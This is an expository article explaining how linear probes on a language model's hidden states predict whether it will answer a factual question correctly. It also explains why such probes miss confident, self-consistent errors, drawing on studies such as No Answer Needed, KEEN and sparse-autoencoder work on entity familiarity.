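# Linear probes for a language model's knowledge boundary, and the confident errors they miss

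## What a knowledge boundary, a hidden state and a probe are

A language model will answer almost any factual question, whether or not it learned the fact in training. Some of its wrong answers change when it is asked again, while others stay the same every time and the model gives them high probability. Researchers try to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers the model computes while answering. They often use a linear probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input and returns a score. Probes do this well on many questions but much worse on certain confident errors, so some researchers add a critic, a separate model or tool that judges the answer. The generator is the language model whose answers are being checked.

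### One question through a transformer

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models with roughly 7 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In either model, a ten-token prompt produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers.

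The model converts the top layer's hidden state at the last token into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Before sampling, a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, and temperature 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to sum to 1. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

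Cheang and colleagues, following 2023 work by Geva and colleagues, describe the steps that lead to a correct answer. Early layers build a representation rich in facts about Obama at the position of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the attribute that completes the sentence, "Honolulu". But training text also links Obama strongly with Chicago, where he lived and worked for years before he became president. A model can use that link to complete the birth sentence with "Chicago", through much the same steps.

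### The boundary moves with the test

A language model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from its parameters and those it cannot. Different tests of whether the model can answer a question can put the same question on different sides of that line.

The test of whether a model knows an answer that takes the least compute is to generate a single greedy answer and mark it right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used this test in *No Answer Needed*. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and took the share that were correct. When they needed a yes-or-no label, they usually set the threshold at half. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) uses a stricter rule, under which a question is known if every sampled answer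 is right and unknown if every one is wrong.

Suppose a generator gets a question right in 20 samples out of 30. Under the half-way cut, it counts as knowing the answer. Under the unanimity rule with ten samples, the question will almost always get neither label, since the chance of ten right answers in a row is below 2%. A single greedy answer would probably be correct, but it would not reveal the ten wrong answers. Sampling can also make a generator appear to know something it doesn't. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 picks whole numbers in that range at random and is right about three times in four.

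A model's knowledge boundary also depends on how questions are phrased. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an outward boundary, which contains the facts a model gets right under every phrasing tested, from a wider parametric boundary, which contains those it gets right under at least one phrasing. Facts between the two are "prompt-sensitive", meaning that the model's parameters hold them but some prompts fail to elicit them. Because nobody can test every phrasing, failure on the ones tested doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact.

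Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on that gap in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They kept only questions that a generator answered correctly once by greedy decoding and five more times by sampling. They then added a short preamble before each question, such as a child asking for help with a big school project, and collected the cases where the generator's answer became wrong. All of these questions count as known under the test used to select them.

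*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the boundary by the target model's confidence instead of by graded answers. A question is inside the boundary when the model answers with high confidence and outside when its uncertainty is high. This definition is convenient when there is no answer key, but it counts every confident error as known, so it can't be used to study those errors.

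### Two criteria for a confident error

Papers on this subject often use "hallucination" or "confabulation" for any wrong answer presented as fact, however confident the model is in it. "Confident error" is a narrower term, which researchers define in two main ways.

One criterion is high answer probability. Simhi and colleagues compare the probability of the answer's first token with a threshold, chosen to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions with the child's preamble, the threshold was 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers exceeded it. They also try the gap between the two most probable tokens, and an entropy measure described below.

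The other criterion is agreement across samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and call an error self-consistent only if all 15 match the greedy answer in meaning. Two answers match if each entails the other, according to a language-inference model.

An answer can meet the probability criterion but fail the agreement criterion. Suppose a generator gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6 and "Honolulu" 0.4 as Obama's birthplace, each as a single token. "Chicago" exceeds the 0.5 threshold. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises its probability to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, so the chance that 15 samples all give "Chicago" is 0.69 to the fifteenth power, or roughly 0.4%. The wrong answer would need a starting probability of about 0.82 to have an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples. The reverse is also possible, because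 a generator may word the same wrong answer in many ways, so that every sample agrees in meaning although no first token is very probable. Rates of confident error from studies with different criteria are therefore not directly comparable.

Neither criterion alone is enough to determine whether the generator had the right answer available. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge and certainty as separate axes. It distinguishes two kinds of error that a generator can make while certain: certainty misalignment, where it can answer correctly under another prompt, and an uninformed guess, where it never learned the answer. A better prompt could correct only the first kind.

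### Counting pairs: AUROC and calibration

Most studies score an error detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the fraction of pairs, each made of one error and one correct answer, in which the detector gives the error the higher suspicion score. Ties count as half. Suppose two errors get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The error at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers and the error at 0.4 outranks two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

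AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it at 0.83. It also doesn't require anyone to pick a threshold. For these reasons, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use it for a probe whose raw output is not a probability.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be right are right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict which questions it could answer, then tested it on held-out trivia and on arithmetic. It ranked the arithmetic questions better, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.864 for trivia. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was worse on arithmetic, at 0.194 against 0.151. Calibration is necessary for acting on a stated probability, but not for sending the most doubtful tenth of answers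 to a human reviewer.

Because AUROC is an average over pairs, a rare kind of error barely affects it. If a detector's AUROC is 0.90 on ordinary errors and 0.50 on confident ones, and one error in ten is confident, its overall AUROC is 0.86. For the same reason, Simhi and colleagues criticize studies that report only AUROC.

### Sensors that read only the generator

A self-read sensor is an error detector that uses only the generator's own activations or outputs at test time. There are four common kinds.

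Token probability is the simplest signal of whether an answer is true. One multiplies or averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and distrusts answers with low values. This takes almost no extra computation, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so it is a weak signal of truth unless one corrects for both.

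The generator can also judge its own answer. In Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) method, the prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, then offers the options "True" and "False". The experimenter reads the probability the model assigns to "True". Their models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. On short-answer tasks, they did better when the prompt also listed five sampled answers for comparison.

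Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023, measures how far sampled answers disagree in meaning. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, which is minus the sum of p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. If six samples in ten say "Chicago" and four say "Honolulu", estimating p from these counts gives an entropy of 0.67 in natural-log units. If all ten say "Chicago", the entropy is zero, whether the answer is a self-consistent error or a fact the generator reliably gets right. For the model Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy on errors that vary between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A figure below 0.5 is not surprising, since their definition selects errors that never vary, while some correct answers do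 vary and so have higher entropy than those errors.

A probe reads a hidden state instead of the output. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The generator's parameters don't change. The hidden state can come from the last token of a finished answer, as in Tan and colleagues, or from the last token of the question, as in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probe can therefore give its score before the generator writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the same position for computer code and reports an area under the curve of 0.881 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests.

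### From image classifiers to "I know"

Probes began in image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of a trained network and measured how accurately each one identified the object in a picture. They compared the probes, which measure the model without influencing it, to thermometers placed at many points. Hupkes and colleagues later called such tools "diagnostic classifiers", and both names are still used. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

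Alain and Bengio explain that result by saying that the network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use, since a later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it. When a linear probe fails, the information may therefore still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, added an output to language models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. The 0.864 on trivia comes from this work. The training changed the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. The skill also carried over poorly to LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text, where the largest model's predictions scored only 0.606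 after training on trivia alone.

Azaria and Mitchell did not modify the language model. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, in equal numbers, and recorded the model's hidden states as it read each one. They then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. When they asked one of the models directly whether statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, it did little better than chance. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result did not show that a linear probe would be enough. It also judged finished statements, which is a different task from predicting whether an answer the model has not yet given will be right.

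Their title claims that the internal state "knows" when the model is lying, and researchers still dispute that description. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann showed the classifier, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, which a detector of truth should also handle. In support of the description, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe fitted to trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, which is hard to explain by quirks of one dataset. But the probe failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and both the transfer and the failure would also make sense if the probe registered how well the generator was recalling a fact.

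Cheang and colleagues argue outright for the recall reading. For many questions, the two readings lead to the same prediction. If a model is asked where Brenda Johnston, an obscure name, was born and has nothing to recall, it may write "Portland", and a probe for truth and a probe for recall would both score that answer low. The predictions differ for "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", which should score low on a probe for truth but high on a probe for recall.

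## How a probe is trained to tell known from unknown questions

A probe for the knowledge boundary is trained on the generator's own right and wrong answers. The experimenter asks the generator hundreds or thousands of questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves a hidden state for each question. A fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's weights to make its score high for questions the generator answered correctly and low for the rest. A large generator may give the correct birth year for a wrestler when a small one gets it wrong, so each generator needs its own labels and probe.

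### From questions to labels

The questions must include many that the model gets right and many that it gets wrong, because the rule depends on both groups. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets of middling difficulty for this reason. They also avoided multiple choice, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and those lucky guesses put unknown questions in the known group.

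Free-form answers are hard to mark. Marking by word overlap with a reference answer, for example, would count "JFK" as wrong if the reference answer were "John F. Kennedy", and a probe trained on such labels has to fit the marking errors as well. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of marking Qwen-3-8B's answers: word overlap, a small model that scores factual agreement, and another language model acting as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC.

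Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drop the questions a model refuses to answer, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Refusals may well be the easiest "errors" to predict, so counting them can raise a probe's AUROC without making it better at detecting false answers.

A probe can be trained without an answer key. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled each question high or low. Their probe learns to predict that label from a single hidden state, so it doesn't need the ten samples at test time. On questions like those in training, it detected wrong answers about as well as a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong. But a self-consistent error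 has zero entropy, so it gets the same training label as real knowledge.

A probe can be trained with few labels. In the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 160 trivia questions were enough for a solid probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. Srey and colleagues saw only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled answers, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses fifty. Most of the computing time goes to running the generator. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 GPU hours on six models, mainly to collect hidden states, and fitting a probe then took under three minutes on a CPU.

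### Two linear rules

The simplest rule is the difference of means. Average the hidden states of the known questions, average those of the unknown ones, and subtract:

w = (mean known state) − (mean unknown state)

The score of a new hidden state h is the dot product w·h, the sum of h's entries weighted by w. A high score suggests a known question.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. Three known questions have the states (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0), and three unknown ones have (1, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 1). The means are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so w = (2, −1), and the score of a state (x, y) is 2x − y.

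| Hidden state | Label | Score 2x − y | Sum x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | known | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | known | 2 | 4 |
| (4, 0) | known | 8 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | unknown | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | unknown | −3 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | unknown | 3 | 3 |

The known questions have an average score of 5 and the unknown ones 0, so the midpoint threshold is 2.5. This threshold misclassifies the known question at (2, 2), which scores 2, and the unknown question at (2, 1), which scores 3. There are nine ways to pair a known question with an unknown one, and the unknown question scores higher only in the pair formed by these two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

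The last column shows that the direction (1, 1) with a threshold of 3.5 separates the groups perfectly, because the coordinates of every known state add up to 4 and those of every unknown state add up to 3. The difference of means misses this direction because both groups are widely spread along the diagonal from upper left to lower right, and their averages happen to lie far apart along that diagonal too.

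Logistic regression can find the better line. It turns the score into a probability that the question is known, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where b is a constant, then adjusts w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. On these six points, the direction of w approaches (1, 1) if the weights can grow without limit. In practice, software penalizes large weights. With the default penalty in scikit-learn, the library Kossen and colleagues used, the weights are about (0.97, −0.09), and the same two points still fall just on the wrong side of the line.

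That penalty is needed because, with 4,096 numbers per state and a few hundred questions, a linear rule can fit almost any labelling of the training set, even a random one. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) guards against this by compressing each state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before logistic regression, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. It also uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the questions into five parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. It fits the scaling and compression on the training parts alone, so no information about the test questions leaks into the probe.

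Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the difference of means because they wanted to know whether the hidden states contain a single direction for correctness. A more flexible classifier could have succeeded without one. Using a linear probe loses little performance. Srey and colleagues compared linear probes with two kinds of small neural network on Qwen-3-8B. The networks improved results from weak inputs, such as a single summary statistic, but added little when the input was a full hidden state, and they generally did worse on datasets they had not trained on.

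### Choosing a layer and a threshold

Each layer gives a different probe, and researchers usually choose among them by comparing their AUROC on questions set aside for that purpose. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reserved 10,000 trivia questions for this step and used none of them in later tests. Without that separation, the reported score would partly reflect luck in picking the best of many layers.

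A layer chosen using held-out questions from the same dataset can still perform badly on other data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple affirmative statements. From layer 4 onwards, they separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning that in nearly every pair of a true and a false statement, they scored the false one as more likely to be true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. A test on affirmative statements alone would have given no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 5.

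The threshold transfers to a new subject even less well than the direction does. For the model Ministral 8B, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.840. With a threshold also taken from trivia, it classified them with an accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance. A direction and threshold both learned from city questions reached an accuracy of 0.774. A shift in all the scores can produce this pattern. In the worked example, adding 6 to every score leaves the AUROC at 8/9 but lifts all six points above the threshold of 2.5, so the rule classifies every question as known and is right half the time. Using a probe to trigger refusals on a new subject therefore requires some labelled questions from that subject, at least to reset the threshold.

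### What reaches each token position

Because attention does not use later tokens, a hidden state contains no information from the text that follows it, which limits what a probe can detect at each position.

| Token the probe reads | What can affect its hidden state | Cost at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject's name | The name and any words before it | One short pass; the score can serve every question about that subject |
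| Last token of the question | The whole question, but not the answer drawn | One pass over the question, with no writing |
| Last token of the answer | The question and the finished answer | Writing the answer |
| Last token of the exact answer inside a longer reply | The question and the reply up to that point | Writing the answer, then locating it in the reply |

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question lets a system decline or look something up before generating an answer. But it cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question. When asked where Obama was born, a model might say "Chicago" 60% of the time and "Honolulu" 40% of the time. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same whichever answer the model then gives, so the probe can at best give both a 40% chance of being right.

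Reading after the answer removes that limit but doesn't always help much. Orgad and colleagues compared positions on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and let the models reply at any length. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.77 and 0.81. The best position for both models was the last token of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, where the AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. The gap was much larger on a mathematics dataset, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 at the end of the question to 0.92 and 0.95 at the exact answer.

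These figures suggest that much of the information about trivia is available before the model writes anything, while much of the information about a calculation appears only as the model carries it out. The measurements also show that the signal is strong just after the question, fades as the sentence unfolds and peaks again at the answer itself, so the end of a long reply is a poor place to look for it. To find the exact answer in a free-form reply, Orgad and colleagues use a second call to a language model.

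A probe on finished answers can also be trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *LUMOS* (2026) does this by pairing every question with one of each. Since each question appears once under each label, recognising hard questions cannot help the probe. But this tests only whether the hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and doesn't test whether the model will generate the right one.

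### *No Answer Needed* in detail

The most thorough test of linear probes at the end of the question is *No Answer Needed*, by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Because a probe needs access to hidden states, they used open models, six in total, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three contained factual questions built from public tables: the country a city belongs to, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won gold in a given Olympic event. The other two contained one-step arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K's word problems. The AUROC values are averages over five folds.

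| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
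| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

Five of the six models score higher on cities than on the trivia the probe was trained on. Transfer is weaker on medals and almost absent on GSM8K.

The experiment compared the probe with two baselines. In one, the model stated its confidence as a percentage. In the other, a classifier predicted success from an embedding of the question, a vector computed by a different model without access to the generator's hidden states. On TriviaQA itself, a logistic-regression version of this classifier beat the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. A version using boosted decision trees beat the probe for all six models, with AUROCs between 0.834 and 0.898. Much of what predicts success on trivia is therefore in the wording of the question.

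The probe generally transferred better to the other datasets than the two baselines did, but not in every case. It led the better baseline by 6 to 12 points (hundredths of AUROC) on birth years and by 7 to 22 on cities. On one-step arithmetic it led by at least 16 points for five models, but for Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835. The paper's text also reports a lead of 4 to 15 points on medals, but in its table the lead is under one point for Mistral 7B, and the text-only classifier beats the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B.

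Probe performance was low in the early layers, rose until about the middle of the network and then levelled off. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 for Mistral 7B, 18 of 36 for Ministral 8B and 44 of 64 for the DeepSeek model, but much later for Llama 3.3 70B, at 76 of 80. The researchers chose layer 76 using trivia questions, and on arithmetic they reported 0.835 at that layer, against 0.979 at layer 32 when they picked a layer for each dataset separately.

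Choosing a layer specifically for GSM8K did not fix the poor transfer, and the highest value was still only 0.678. Using more trivia questions didn't help either. The probe transferred well to one-step arithmetic, so the failure concerns problems with several steps rather than numbers as such. The prompt may have made it worse, because its worked examples gave only the final number, with no intermediate steps. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems. Solving them takes a chain of calculations, so a direction learned from recalling single facts is unlikely to track success on them.

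Some models responded to certain questions with "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. Those questions had the lowest probe scores, below questions the models answered incorrectly. This is partly because refusals counted as wrong answers in training and so helped set the probe's direction. But the labels alone don't require refusals to score lower than other errors, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the direction also tracks confidence. Their hand-picked examples of extreme scores fit this interpretation. For example, Mistral 7B said the writer A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong.

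### Scoring the subject before there is a question

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, moved the reading position earlier, to the subject's name. They give the model the text "This document describes Napoleon", without a question, and read the hidden states at the last token of the name. Their probe, KEEN, averages the hidden states of three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way up the network, takes a weighted sum, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They train it to predict the proportion of about five questions on the subject that the model answers correctly.

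Across 3,472 subjects and six models, predicted and actual accuracy on held-out subjects correlated at 0.58 to 0.68. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about two-fifths of the variation between subjects. Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for how often a subject appears in training text, correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe's score reflects more than how well known a subject is. The score also falls as the model hedges on a larger share of questions. Probes trained separately to predict the factual accuracy of whole biographies reached correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

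Another experiment separates what the hidden states contain from what the model can output. Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. For the 20 subjects tested, accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN score by 0.18. The model got worse at questions about other subjects, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of those subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

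The researchers then copied the subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the layers between. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original average. The hidden states still contained the facts, but the later layers had stopped extracting them. A probe at the subject's name will therefore classify a subject as known even when the model can no longer answer questions about it.

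By design, the method also gives each named subject a single score. Obama gets the same score whether the question is about his birthplace or the year he took office, and a score of 0.55 for Napoleon does not show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Some questions, such as how exercise affects mental health, have no named subject to score.

### Why transfer is uneven

A probe can work on questions about cities and fail on word problems because different datasets yield different directions. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for each of 16 datasets, at every layer of nine models. Most probes predicted correctness better than chance on their own dataset, but most were close to chance on the others.

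The researchers also compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all pairs had a similarity close to 0. They conclude that a pretrained model has several largely independent kinds of uncertainty.

Probes can transfer between similar datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on any one of three sets of mathematical word problems, including GSM8K, predicted success on the other two. Factual datasets also shared some of their signal. Orgad and colleagues found the same grouping in their own ten datasets, where probes transferred among factual recall tasks and among common-sense reasoning tasks. They add that most of the transfer between unlike tasks was no better than the model's output probabilities could achieve. On this account, TriviaQA and GSM8K each have a usable direction, but a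 probe trained on one learns the wrong direction for the other.

Low cosine similarity between two rules is weaker evidence for separate kinds of uncertainty than it looks. The two rules in the worked example, (2, −1) and (1, 1), have a cosine of only 0.32, yet one orders eight of the nine pairs correctly and the other orders all nine. This is a bigger problem in thousands of dimensions, because a probe fitted to a few hundred examples is noisy, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can be nearly orthogonal. The failed predictions on other datasets are better evidence because they show directly that the rules disagree about which questions are hard.

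Even so, a common direction may exist despite a failed prediction. A probe trained on one dataset uses whatever separates right from wrong answers there, including cues that have nothing to do with knowledge. Kossen and colleagues found an example in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of its questions take a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for varied replies, so a probe can predict semantic entropy well by recognising the question's format. That cue is useless on a dataset without yes-or-no questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect something similar in their small datasets, whose directions transferred less reliably than the one from TriviaQA. They suggest that the variety of trivia questions leaves fewer such cues.

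If probes transfer poorly because they learn shortcuts, training on several datasets at once should help, since a cue that works on only one of them becomes less useful. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests this. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on three datasets together and testing on a fourth improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tried. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 42 and 33 points on two of the held-out datasets.

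*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for the related task of detecting false or dishonest statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Some probes trained on a single type of falsehood failed badly on others, but one trained on all types did well on each. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that it would work on a type left out of training, since the training set included every type.

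These results are consistent with both a shared direction and several specific ones. Cohen and colleagues also found that probes from instruction-tuned models transferred better than probes from the corresponding base models. Transfer also depends on the choice of label. When Kossen and colleagues tested on a dataset left out of training, probes trained on semantic entropy beat those trained on correctness labels by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. One explanation they offer is that disagreement among a model's samples is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

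## What inside the model the probe picks up

A probe that predicts right answers from a hidden state could be detecting how familiar the subject's name is, whether the particular fact is available, or how uncertain the model is in general. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show which, because the three are usually correlated. To separate them, researchers change a model's activations or weights during its computation and record what happens to the answer.

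### Recall in three steps

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute. The study used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

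In the first step, feed-forward networks in the early layers add facts about the subject at the last token of its name. To see what a hidden state there contains, the researchers converted it into token scores, as the model normally does only at the top layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper-middle layers, close to half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Cancelling the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2 cut the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

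In the second step, attention carries the relation to the last token of the sentence. In the third, attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention from the last token to other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation's tokens cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens cut it by up to 60%, with the largest effect at higher layers. The extraction is selective, since the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's hidden state pointed to, but first in the update that the attention layer sent to the last token.

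This account differs from Cheang and colleagues' summary in that the relation travels first and the transfer from the subject is itself the extraction.

A signal that the model can answer a question correctly could therefore arise in two places. At the subject's name, the hidden state may hold many facts about the subject or almost none, and Gottesman and Geva's KEEN probe appears to use this difference. At the end of the question, the attention heads may have extracted a clear attribute or very little. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Geva and colleagues did not examine wrong answers.

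The mechanism also helps explain why invented answers are plausible. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many attributes of the right type, whoever the subject is. When a question asks for a birthplace, these heads raise the scores of city names even if the person's name contributes almost nothing, so the model writes a city such as "Portland". Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

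### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity at the subject's name in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

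x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, and b is a constant. Each a is a number, called a latent, that measures how strongly its direction is present. Training penalizes both the error in rebuilding x and the number of nonzero latents. Most latents are therefore zero on any given token, and the others often correspond to a recognisable topic. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns its directions without labels. The researchers needed labels only to pick out the latents that track familiarity.

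To get those labels, they took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for several attributes of each, using prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest. The rule is lenient, because Wikidata supplied up to six attributes for a film, including its director, genre and cast, so a film could count as known even if the model got four wrong.

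For each latent, they computed a separation score, the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A latent active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown names would score 0.7. They then compared each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent with the highest, so that one that worked only for basketball players would not be chosen. They repeated the procedure with the subtraction reversed to find a latent for unknown entities. In the smaller Gemma model, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

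The two latents responded to small changes in a name. The known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity latent on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same happened with the film title "12 Angry Men" and the altered "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of them and the known-entity latent on 6%. When the researchers repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. Some titles may have resembled older ones, which could explain why the unknown-entity latent was not active on every new song.

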